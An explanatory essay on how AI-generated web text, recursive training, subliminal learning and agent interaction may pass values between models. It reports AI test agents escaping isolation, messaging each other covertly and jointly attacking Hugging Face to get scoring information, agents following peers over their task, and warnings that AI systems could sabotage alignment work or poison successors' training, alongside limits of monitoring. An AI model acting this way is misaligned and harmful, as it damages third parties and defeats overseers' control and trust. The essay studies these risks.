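By August 2026, about 24 per cent of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in training corpora. One detector, a model trained on examples of human and AI writing, checked every page. A second, which measures how predictable a text is to other language models, checked the pages that contained English.

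Detectors make mistakes in both directions. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when very little AI text was online, and used collections of known AI text to find out how much the detectors missed. The simplest correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a detector flags 27 per cent of pages, catches 72 per cent of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of human pages, the true share of AI pages is (27 − 4.5)/(72 − 4.5), or about a third. Their statistical model extends this calculation by letting the error rates differ between kinds of page.

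Their estimate for pages entirely in English is 32.8 per cent. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the flagged share without a correction. They flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, so with a detection rate of 72 per cent, the correction would raise their figure only to 13 per cent. Their low rate of false alarms suggests that they set the detector more strictly, which would also have made it miss more AI text. Such estimates depend heavily on how much AI editing a page needs before it counts.

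The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release, though according to Pew Research Center's account of the method, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in a sample carry a publication date. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 29.5 per cent for .com addresses and about 6 per cent for .edu and .gov. The figure is 11.6 per cent on the sites that other important sites link to most, compared with 27.5 per cent on the least connected. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 40 per cent for news contributions on Medium and Quora, but only 2.5 per cent for Reddit posts up to mid-2024.

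These are shares of the web, and a training corpus can have a much higher or lower share of AI text, depending on which pages the developer keeps and how often the model trains on them. But models' habits are already changing the text available for training. Bestvater and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent on recently published pages, and the frequency of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled. Values are harder to count than em dashes, so studying how they change requires modelling and experiments.

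### Drift in the simplest case

Suppose researchers score human texts for their attitude to some question, and the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. A very simple model estimates the mean and variance from n of these texts, then generates n new texts by drawing their scores from the estimated distribution. The next model makes its estimates from only those new texts, and the process repeats.

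The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too small on average, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean, and a sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The expected variance after t generations is

E[σ²_t] = (1 − 1/n)^t σ²₀

With n = 100, the variance falls by 1 per cent each generation, so after 100 generations it has dropped from 100 to about 37.

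That figure is an average over many possible chains, and a few chains with unusually large variances raise it. A typical chain keeps only about 13 per cent of its variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the usual correction for bias in the variance estimate, stops the average from shrinking, but the typical chain still loses almost two-thirds of its variance. The mean also drifts, and after 100 generations it is typically about 8 points from 50, equally likely to be above or below.

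Real corpora are far larger. With n = 1,000,000, a chain keeps 99.99 per cent of its expected variance after 100 generations, so drift should hardly affect common opinions, but rare ones are more vulnerable. If three documents in a million express a view, a random sample of a million documents has a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. Once the view is gone, sampling from later models can't bring it back unless one of them reinvents it.

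### Model collapse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that something similar happens to real generative models, and named it model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their finding that when developers train models indiscriminately on model-written text, rare events in the original data vanish and the models' behaviour becomes much narrower. Later work found the same kind of damage in image and code models.

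Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this depends on throwing the old data away. If each generation adds its text to a growing pool and the next learns from all of it, the damage stays limited. The toy example shows why. With a pool, generation k multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/(n k²)

With n = 100, the chain loses 1 per cent of its variance in the first generation, a quarter as much in the second and a ninth as much in the third. The losses shrink so quickly that it keeps about 98 per cent of its variance however long it runs, even though only 1 per cent of the pool is human text by the hundredth generation. Each new batch of errors has little effect because it is a small part of what the next model learns from.

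By 2026 most researchers accept that replacing data has very different results from accumulating it, but they disagree about how much protection accumulation gives. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that stability also depends on how good the first model was and how the amount of data grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a small, fixed proportion of human text isn't enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. For image generators, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a small proportion of synthetic data does serious damage in some experiments, while in others it does none or even helps.

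Some of the disagreement comes from the word "collapse". People often use it for models that get worse with each round of training until they are useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it much more broadly, as a model doing significantly worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, but such a model may still work very well.

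Developers can therefore probably avoid total collapse by keeping their human text. Common Crawl's web archive, which goes back to 2008, is one source of it. But a model that writes fluent, varied text can still express different values from the people whose writing trained the first model.

### Iterated learning and the pull of the prior

Drift moves a chain in no particular direction. Bias does have a direction, and the theory of iterated learning predicts where it leads. Griffiths and Kalish worked out the main result in 2007, for learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner begins with a prior P(h), the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before it has seen anything. It sees some data d from its teacher, draws a hypothesis at random in proportion to the updated probabilities P(h | d), and produces data for the next learner. If the teachers' hypotheses are distributed according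 to the prior, the learners' will be too:

Σ_h P(h) Σ_d P(d | h) P(h′ | d) = Σ_d P(d) P(h′ | d) = P(h′)

As long as any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other, a chain approaches the same distribution wherever it starts, so the first teacher's views have no influence in the long run.

Suppose each learner ends up favouring either small or large families, and the prior gives small families a probability of 0.8. Each learner reads one essay by the previous learner, and nine in ten essays match their author's view. If the first teacher favours large families, the first learner has a 37 per cent chance of favouring small ones. The chance rises to 57 per cent for the second learner and 77 per cent for the fifth, and eventually settles at 80 per cent. If each learner reads more essays, the chance takes longer to reach 80 per cent but still settles there.

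The result depends on learners choosing hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability. If each learner instead adopted the most probable hypothesis, this chain would settle at 50 per cent, and a chain with a stronger prior would favour small families every time.

A language model's closest equivalent to an explicit prior is what it tends to write before it trains on the new text, which depends on its architecture and earlier training. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* applies iterated learning to models that generate training examples for their successors. If the theory roughly holds, the values at the end of a long chain of models should depend more on the models' own tendencies than on the text that began the chain. This might make a chain that starts from hateful text milder, but it might also erase an unusual moral tradition.

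Fresh human text in every generation slows this down. As an illustration, let h be the average view in human text, π the view that the models tend towards, k the fraction of the distance to π that each generation covers, and α the share of fresh human text. The chain settles at

m* = [αh + (1 − α)kπ] / [α + (1 − α)k]

If k = 0.1 and a tenth of the text is human, the final position is 47 per cent of the way from the human view to the models' own. If half the text is human, it is 9 per cent of the way. A small share of human text can keep rare views from disappearing but still leave the average view far from where it started.

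### Experiments on opinions

Most recursive experiments measure the quality or variety of text, but a few measure opinions. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) started with tweets by United States senators. The study ran chains of 20 generations on five datasets, in which the share of left-wing tweets ranged from none to all. The first model trained on human tweets and wrote new ones, which went into a pool with more human tweets for the next model to train on. Each generation used a fresh copy of one of four small pretrained models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Another language model judged the politics of the generated tweets.

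Neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones on both sides rarer, while the shares of moderate left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. On average, chains that started strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing moved towards the middle. Those that started moderately left-wing became more left-wing, and those that started moderately right-wing crossed over to the left.

A single pull towards a point slightly left of neutral would produce all three effects. Suppose every chain moves halfway to −2 on a made-up scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right). A chain that starts at −8 ends at −5, one at −1 ends at −1.5, one at 1 ends at −0.5, and one at 8 ends at 3. Iterated learning predicts a pattern like this, in which the point that chains move towards depends on the learners. The model that judged the tweets could also have contributed, if its neutral point was slightly off.

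*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote continuations of passages from those articles, and the next generation trained on the continuations, for ten rounds. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), a half-billion-parameter model wrote professional biographies and trained on them for five rounds. In one version, the model completed the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The paper measured how unevenly the model recognised the occupations of men and women in human-written biographies, for instance when it had to choose between nurse and physician.

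| Experiment | What it measures | First model, trained on human text | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, only model-written text after the first round | Right-leaning articles | 53.7% | 67.6% at the peak, in round 6 |
| The same, keeping 10% real articles | Right-leaning articles | 53.7% | 41.9% in round 10 |
| Trained on centrist articles, keeping 10% real ones | Centrist articles | 72.9% | 88.2% in round 10 |
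| Proskurina and colleagues, completing real openings | Gender gap score | 13.2 | 19.4 in round 5 |
| The same model, writing whole biographies | Gender gap score | 13.2 | 18.8 in round 2, 13.5 in round 5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the centrist experiment that bias can grow even when real articles prevent collapse. The quality of the text held up, but the real articles added back each round were all centrist, so the rise from 73 to 88 per cent brought the model closer to its human data. The same explanation fits the balanced experiment. A third of the real articles there were right-leaning, and keeping some of the real articles pulled the right-leaning share down towards a third. In both cases a little human text had a large effect on the average opinion.

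The rise to 67.6 per cent is better evidence of bias that grows by itself. Before any of this training, 46.8 per cent of what GPT-2 wrote was right-leaning, so the chain moved well beyond both the human articles and the model's original tendency. One possible reason is that the model always chose the most probable next word, which can exaggerate a small lean. But the text had become largely incoherent by the tenth round, and a classifier trained on real news may not give meaningful labels to text like that.

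They also looked for separate causes inside the model. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with political bias, 1,033 with text quality, and 389 with both. They take the small overlap as a sign that different neurons are responsible for bias and collapse. But if the two groups were unrelated, about 364 neurons would be in both by chance. The overlap shows no special connection between bias and collapse, but it doesn't show that they have separate causes.

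The biography results were mixed. In both versions, the gap widened in the first round while the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, which supports the claim that bias can grow before other damage becomes obvious. In the version with whole biographies, the gap then returned almost to its starting point, but by then the knowledge score had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent, so the model may have been making more mistakes about everyone. Neither version showed a steady trend on a separate test of gender stereotypes.

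The other common design is a transmission chain, like the storytelling experiments with people. Each model rewrites the previous model's text, without any training. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez et al., 2024) described cumulative changes in such chains, and attractors, which are properties that texts move towards from different starting points. Attractors are also the central idea of a school of research on human culture that emphasises transformation over selection (Jansson, *The dynamics of cultural systems*, 2026).

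The recursive experiments leave out post-training, although most AI text on the web presumably comes from chatbots that have been through it. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, had nine models write 56,700 news articles based on descriptions of 2,100 human ones. Models trained to follow instructions had a consistent political bias and differed markedly from models that had only been pretrained. If articles from the instruction-trained models get into the next corpus, a bias that one company introduced in post-training becomes part of what other companies' models learn in pretraining.

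### Selection, filters and deliberate synthetic text

Kovač and colleagues point out that their chains have no people in them, whereas in practice people may stop using a model that writes badly. Someone who asks a chatbot for five versions of an article and publishes one is selecting among its outputs. Suppose models write equal numbers of articles for and against some policy, and people publish 60 per cent of the articles in favour and 50 per cent of those against. If each new model reproduces the mix it finds on the web, the odds in favour grow by a factor of 1.2 per generation:

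1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

After ten generations, 86 per cent of the articles are in favour, even though no model had a bias of its own. Selection can also protect quality. Wang and colleagues cite work on image generators in which users slowed the deterioration by picking out the best images.

Developers can try to filter out AI text, but the detectors are too weak to remove most of it reliably. Of the English pages, 32.8 per cent contain AI text. A filter that catches 72 per cent of it and wrongly removes 4.5 per cent of human pages would leave a corpus in which about an eighth of the pages still contain AI text. For other languages, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught only 36 per cent of known AI text. Such a filter also acts as a form of selection, because the human pages it removes are the ones that resemble AI writing. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in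 corpora, lists curation among the factors that determine what survives recursive training. Filtering by content can also fail because models can pass on some traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits.

Many developers also generate training text on purpose, often by having a strong model write examples for a smaller one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such text over-represents majority views, that a student model can end up with an exaggerated version of its teacher's biases, and that each further round makes this worse. The experiment on gender and occupations partly supports this, though its later rounds show that the effect doesn't always keep growing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, synthetic documents improved the model's choices. The direction of the change depends on what the developer asks for and which outputs they keep.

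Developers therefore have more control over values when they generate synthetic training text themselves than when they use text from the web. A company can check a sample of its own examples, remove a slant and generate more. It has much less influence over the millions of pages that other people made with other companies' models.

### Has this changed a deployed model?

None of these experiments tested a deployed assistant. The largest model in the three recursive studies of opinions and bias had 1.7 billion parameters, and all three studies further trained already pretrained models on narrow collections of text, such as tweets or biographies. They show that recursive training can change opinions in small models, but not whether it has changed the values of any system that people use.

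The effect of AI-written training text on values would be hard to isolate even with access to a company's models, because successive releases usually also differ in their filters, post-training and size. If assistants from different companies began to express more similar values, the cause could be recursive training, since they all learn from a web that the others have helped to write. Or the companies could be hiring similar raters and copying each other's methods, which would have the same result even with no AI text in their corpora.

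## Do AI systems pass values directly to one another?

One model can influence another indirectly through text on the web. Developers also train models directly on other models' answers, agents built on language models exchange messages while they work, and AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Any of these could pass values on. How closely this resembles cultural evolution depends on whether the receiving system becomes more like its source, whether alternatives compete, and whether changes build up over generations.

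### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student named that animal as its favourite more often than before, although the training text never mentioned it.

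The procedure has five steps, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, followed when they repeated the experiment:

1. An instruction tells the teacher, for example, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher produces 30,000 continuations of number lists.
3. A filter removes every continuation that isn't purely numbers in the right format, and 10,000 of the rest become the training set.
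4. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on this set. A control student trains on numbers from a copy that never had the instruction.
5. Both students answer neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and written-out reasoning instead of numbers. The traits they passed on included misalignment as well as preferences for particular animals.

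The effect can be very large. Van der Weijden and his co-authors extended the experiment to politicians, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. They also tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the panda-loving teacher's list about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

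### Why it can happen

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem proved by Cloud and colleagues. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data, in a small enough step, can't move it away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own loss.

The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher has taken one small training step, Δ_T, that makes it fonder of owls. The student now adjusts its parameters to copy the teacher's outputs on some inputs. Let J be the matrix that records how much each of those outputs changes when each parameter changes. If the student reduces its squared error by gradient descent, its own step is approximately

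Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and therefore

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

The two steps can be at right angles but can't point in opposite directions. The inputs don't need to relate to owls, because the parameters that hold the preference also slightly affect the numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different too, and the two steps could point in opposite directions.

The theorem explains why the effect is possible but not how large it will be. It covers one small training step, whereas real training takes many. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training. A teacher that loves owls only because it was instructed to has the same parameters as the student, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

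### How general is the effect?

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed from teacher to student only if the two shared a base model or had bases that behaved alike. This requirement may partly reflect the use of numbers. Vo and colleagues report that Aden-Ali and others have since found traits passing between different architectures through ordinary language.

Results also vary between traits and between models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found stronger transmission for politicians than for animals, and weaker transmission through chess moves than through numbers. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the target animal, including when the target was elephants, dogs or tigers. Ministral showed almost no effect with any trait. The researchers couldn't repeat the original paper's main experiments because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in them.

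A dispute over training methods matters more for judging the risk. Many researchers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on this method, and Vo and colleagues report that it disappeared in that study when training adjusted all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found the effect reliably only with low-rank training, but they treat this as a clue to the mechanism. The strongest original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and they can't settle the question because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service worked. If the critics are right, subliminal learning matters for fine-tuning with LoRA but much less for pretraining, which adjusts all the parameters.

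Training on ordinary prose can have the same effect as training on numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's paraphrases of text unrelated to the teacher's traits. Of five traits, two passed to the students strongly, two weakly and one not detectably. The study used one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student, and its checks can't completely rule out slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases.

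A student may also acquire a trait that its teacher didn't have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures this by comparing a student's answers before and after training:

gain(z, y) = log P(student of teacher z answers y) − log P(untrained student answers y)

A teacher that prefers emerald might make its student more likely to choose another shade of green. In the paper, traits formed clusters, and transfer was stronger within a cluster, so a test for only the teacher's own trait can miss what the student has learned. An answer can still be rare after a large gain, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent counts as much as a rise from 1 to 10 per cent. In the Price equation, transfer to a related trait belongs in the transmission term.

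Human culture has no close equivalent. A student who copies his teacher's arithmetic doesn't pick up her views on family size. Tone of voice may come closest, since it can reveal an opinion the speaker never states, but a listener can usually notice it.

### A preference passed down ten generations

Most studies of subliminal learning stop after one student model, but Vo and colleagues continued for ten generations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 short answers that named the owl, then had each copy continue lists of numbers. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on the numbers the previous generation had written.

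They measured the preference by how often a model mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. As a second measure, they compared the model's internal activity with the original model's to see how far it had moved in the direction that training on owls had moved the teachers. The table gives averages for three chains, with the teachers' internal movement set to 1.

| Model | Answers mentioning owls | Internal movement |
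|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0 |
| Teachers | 100% | 1 |
| First generation | 56% | about 0.75 |
| Tenth generation | 21% | about 0.58 |
| Tenth generation, without the default instruction | 0% | 0.26–0.29 |

The last row is the most worrying because the models kept the trait in a setting where a test of behaviour would have missed it. Qwen normally begins every conversation with a short default instruction, and all the training used it. When the researchers removed it, no tenth-generation model mentioned an owl, yet the internal measure stayed positive on every question. Adding those models' internal change to an untrained copy made it mention owls in 19 per cent of answers, again without the default instruction.

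The preference is therefore inherited, but it weakens with each generation. After the first step, the share of answers mentioning owls fell by about 14 per cent per generation up to the fifth generation, and by about 7 per cent after that. Ten generations are too few to show whether the share would reach zero. The decline fits the theory of iterated learning, since every student started as a model that never mentioned owls.

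The filter selected among teachers, although the experiment didn't put different preferences into competition. Eight teachers had the same training except for its random elements, and all mentioned owls in every answer, yet the share of their output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. In one extra chain, the teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so its student had very little to train on and the preference died out. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three main teachers for their high pass rates, so a typical chain might do worse.

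Nothing built up over the generations, partly because each one started from a fresh copy of the model and could keep only what the latest numbers conveyed. Vo and colleagues cite a similar study by Roe and others, which used ordinary text and seven traits. Traits usually faded or stayed level, and in the rare cases where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. Neither design resembles a market in which one popular model supplies training data for many others. In such a market, a trait could become common even if every student model had a weaker version of it.

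### Conventions among agents

A student model's parameters change when it trains, but agents can influence each other without training. Two agents may act alike because one copied the other or because both read the same message. They may also be copies of one model that respond to the same situation in the same way, like the identical jukeboxes in Tooby and Cosmides's account of evoked culture. None of this requires a change in values that persists after the messages are gone.

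Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five rounds but wasn't told that a larger group existed.

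At first the agents rarely matched, but in three of the four models tested, every agent was choosing the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. When two letters were available, an agent that had succeeded in its first round used the same letter again 99 per cent of the time, and one that had failed switched 97 per cent of the time.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when no agent had preferred them at the start. With only Q and M available, agents running on Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But after playing M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, an agent chose M next in 85 per cent of trials. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45 per cent. This asymmetry gave M an advantage, which agents then reinforced by matching one another.

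A developer who tested one agent at a time, with no history, would find no preference for any letter and would fail to predict what the group did. The letters competed, and one won even though all of them earned the same points. Its advantage came from how agents interpreted conflicting experience, so in Nettle's terms it began as biased transformation.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. The number depended on the model and on which letter was already established. In one case a single agent in a group of 48 was enough, while in another the committed agents had to make up 67 per cent of the group. Comparable experiments with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

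These agents inherited a convention through their records of earlier rounds, but nothing accumulated, because a group that had agreed on a letter kept choosing it. An agent with its record erased would again choose almost evenly, since its parameters hadn't changed. The researchers' instructions set the aim of scoring points, which stayed the same throughout. A choice between letters is also very different from a moral view, and Ashery and colleagues name conventions about gender and race as a subject for later work.

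### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

A much larger case occurred by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the messages and about 1,300 records of what agents did, including their written reasoning, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

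Participation in the attack spread quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it. Hundreds dropped other projects after an agent posted that a first method of attack worked.

Most of the agents got news of an opportunity from one another, rather than a new desire to attack. They already wanted to pass a test that many couldn't pass honestly, and they hoped Hugging Face held information about the scoring program. METR had another model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one internal OpenAI model, so they were also likely to respond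 alike.

In some cases, though, messages from other agents changed what an agent was trying to do. One agent still had a large budget for its own task when others urged it to end its run early as an experiment that might benefit the group. It hesitated over losing its own chance, then agreed, writing "Sacrifice rational." Another recognised that the attack was outside its task but added "peers doing it. We should continue."

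Restraint could spread in the same way. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

These examples show agents giving weight to the group's aims, but not where that tendency came from. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If so, the messages may have triggered a disposition that training had already created. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and it reports no comparison with agents that had the same tasks but never saw the board.

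### What accumulated on the message board

The board is better evidence for cultural accumulation than for shared values. The agent that started it was running low on budget when another agent arrived with the same task and far more left. The first sent the second its compressed notes, and the second then organised hundreds of others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

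Agents also invented and copied ways of working together. One created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created one, apparently independently, and other agents began leaving messages in it. Later an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and, seven minutes after its creation, decided to copy the convention. By 13 July agents had used mailboxes for about 19,500 messages. In Kulveit's terms, the first mailbox had an R of zero, while the later version produced copies.

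Other conventions included writing VETO to object to a plan and HOLD to ask others to wait, but these worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted the keys needed for this, and another wave of agents picked up the practice after the period METR studied.

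In this case, agents inherited variants, some variants did better than others, and useful knowledge outlasted the agents that produced it. This happened within a few days and, as far as METR's account shows, without any change to the agents' parameters. The copying rate is hard to establish because copies of one model often produce the same idea independently. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. That model made mistakes in the analysis, and about 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on it.

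The agents mostly learned tactics and rules for cooperation from each other. A new agent without access to the board would have none of these. But training could make what they learned permanent. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cooperating there helped them earn rewards, gradient descent could have strengthened the tendency to cooperate, and later copies would have it from the start. This is an inference that METR didn't investigate.

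### Models that help to build their successors

The model in the July incident was an internal research model that OpenAI said it didn't intend to release. METR notes that such a model could still influence released ones, for example by generating their training data, but it didn't examine whether this one would have. AI developers increasingly use their models for work like generating training data.

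In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

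The figures come from Anthropic, and largely from Claude, the model being measured. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Claude could inflate the result if it tends to overrate its own contribution. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* calls the index a prototype. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by outside researchers, proposes other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the work.

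Even an accurate figure would measure labour, not influence over values. A model may speed up some code tenfold without affecting its successor's values, while a few hours of grading sample answers may affect them considerably if the grades guide post-training.

A blog post also titled *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of future systems. They could also pass on values without intending to. If a model chooses between pairs of answers for its successor to learn from, and slightly favours those that flatter the user, it passes on that tendency, much as parents do when they smile at some of a child's remarks and not at others. If the model writes the examples itself, subliminal learning might add traits that nobody can find by reading the examples. This effect should be weaker if the successor starts from new random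 parameters, but the visible content of the examples would still influence it as usual.

Candidate models or training methods compete when developers test several and keep the ones that do best. If earlier models helped write the tests, they would influence which ones developers keep as well as what later models inherit. Code, tools and documents certainly accumulate from one model to the next. None of the reports on Anthropic's measure shows whether values do, because that would require comparing successive models and tracing a difference to something an earlier one contributed.

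People can still correct what AI systems pass to one another. They supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic says that a monitor checks every action its agents take on its main internal platform, where about 30,000 run at any time. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Such monitors can catch an agent that tries to delete a safety test, but a slight preference for flattering answers, spread over thousands of reasonable-looking grades, would be much harder to notice.

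## Does blaming culture strengthen or weaken the analogy with evolution?

If culture caused most of the human divergence from fitness, humans are weaker evidence that gradient descent will miss its target. They are better evidence of a different danger, that a system which learns from others can pick up values its maker never chose. Whether the evolution argument gains or loses overall depends on which of its claims someone wants to defend. It makes three:

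1. Training a system towards an objective can leave it with other goals.
2. The gap between goals and objective opens when the system's abilities jump.
3. The gap is large enough to be disastrous.

Writers who dispute the analogy rarely separate these three claims, and none of them examines all three with culture as the cause. The effect of culture on each claim therefore has to be inferred from their arguments.

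### Did humans diverge at all?

Jacob Cannell, who thought symbolic language made civilisation possible, denies that there is any failure to explain. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he scores species by how many copies of their genes exist, and humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape. The evolutionary counterpart of the human extinction that AI researchers fear would be a species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing. If that happened often, he argues, we would find evidence of it, such as intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly went extinct or the ruins of cities built by early elephant-like animals. One commenter replied that intelligence may be rare, in which case the lack of ruins is weak evidence of how often intelligent species fail.

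Another commenter rejected the measure. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. Suppose carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than other animals, but every copy of A slightly lowers the number of offspring that all of them have. Let s be the carriers' advantage and k the factor that affects everyone, which falls as A spreads. In one generation,

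carriers: N_A becomes N_A × (1 + s) × k

others: N_0 becomes N_0 × k

The ratio of carriers of A to non-carriers rises by a factor of 1 + s regardless of k, so A takes over even if k falls low enough to wipe out the species. By this standard, a couple who could raise five children but choose to have one are doing badly, no matter how large the population is. Cannell answered that selection among larger groups works against genes like A. His critic replied that competition between genes within a population accounts for nearly all of the selection.

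Cannell hopes that people will eventually move beyond biology, and says that genetic evolution is "being usurped by memetic/info evolution". His critic counted this hope itself as a divergence, because selection on genes doesn't favour it. Cannell fairly replied that an event that hasn't happened yet isn't evidence. But another commenter pointed out that the past fits many criteria equally well, so it can't show which one is correct. Selection might have favoured copies of genes in DNA, or copies in any format that does the same job. People who moved their minds into computers would score zero on the first criterion and perhaps very well on the second.

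Culture produced both the population growth that Cannell cites and the low birth rates that his critics point to. People learned farming, sanitation and vaccination from each other, and some of the same channels later spread the idea that two children are enough. The growth lasted for thousands of years, while birth rates have been falling for less than three centuries. A process that its maker doesn't steer can therefore improve results by the original measure for a long time before making them worse, so years of good results from AI models that learn from each other would be only limited reassurance.

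Cannell's objection is strongest against the claim that the gap between human goals and fitness is disastrous. A commenter who disagreed with much of his post accepted that humans clearly haven't failed catastrophically at fitness so far. The objection is weakest against the claim that other goals can arise, since humans can be numerous without aiming at fitness.

### Unintended goals

No animal aims at inclusive fitness itself, so the modest claim that a system need not want what its training favoured doesn't depend on culture. But blaming culture weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim that divergence is the normal result. Other species have little culture, and their behaviour mostly serves their fitness. If humans are an exception because they began to learn values from one another, then natural selection usually produced the behaviour it favoured. Humans would then be an example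 of what an additional source of values can do, not of a training process that misses its target by itself.

A language model has an additional source of values because it learns from text before anyone rewards its answers. That text is full of human values, including a great deal about honesty, kindness and fairness. Early human culture, by contrast, could not teach inclusive fitness, because no ancestral society had the concept.

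According to the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, one of many notable differences between AI training and natural selection is that pretraining on human text requires a model to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. This makes those concepts more likely to shape the model's motivations, although the essay grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

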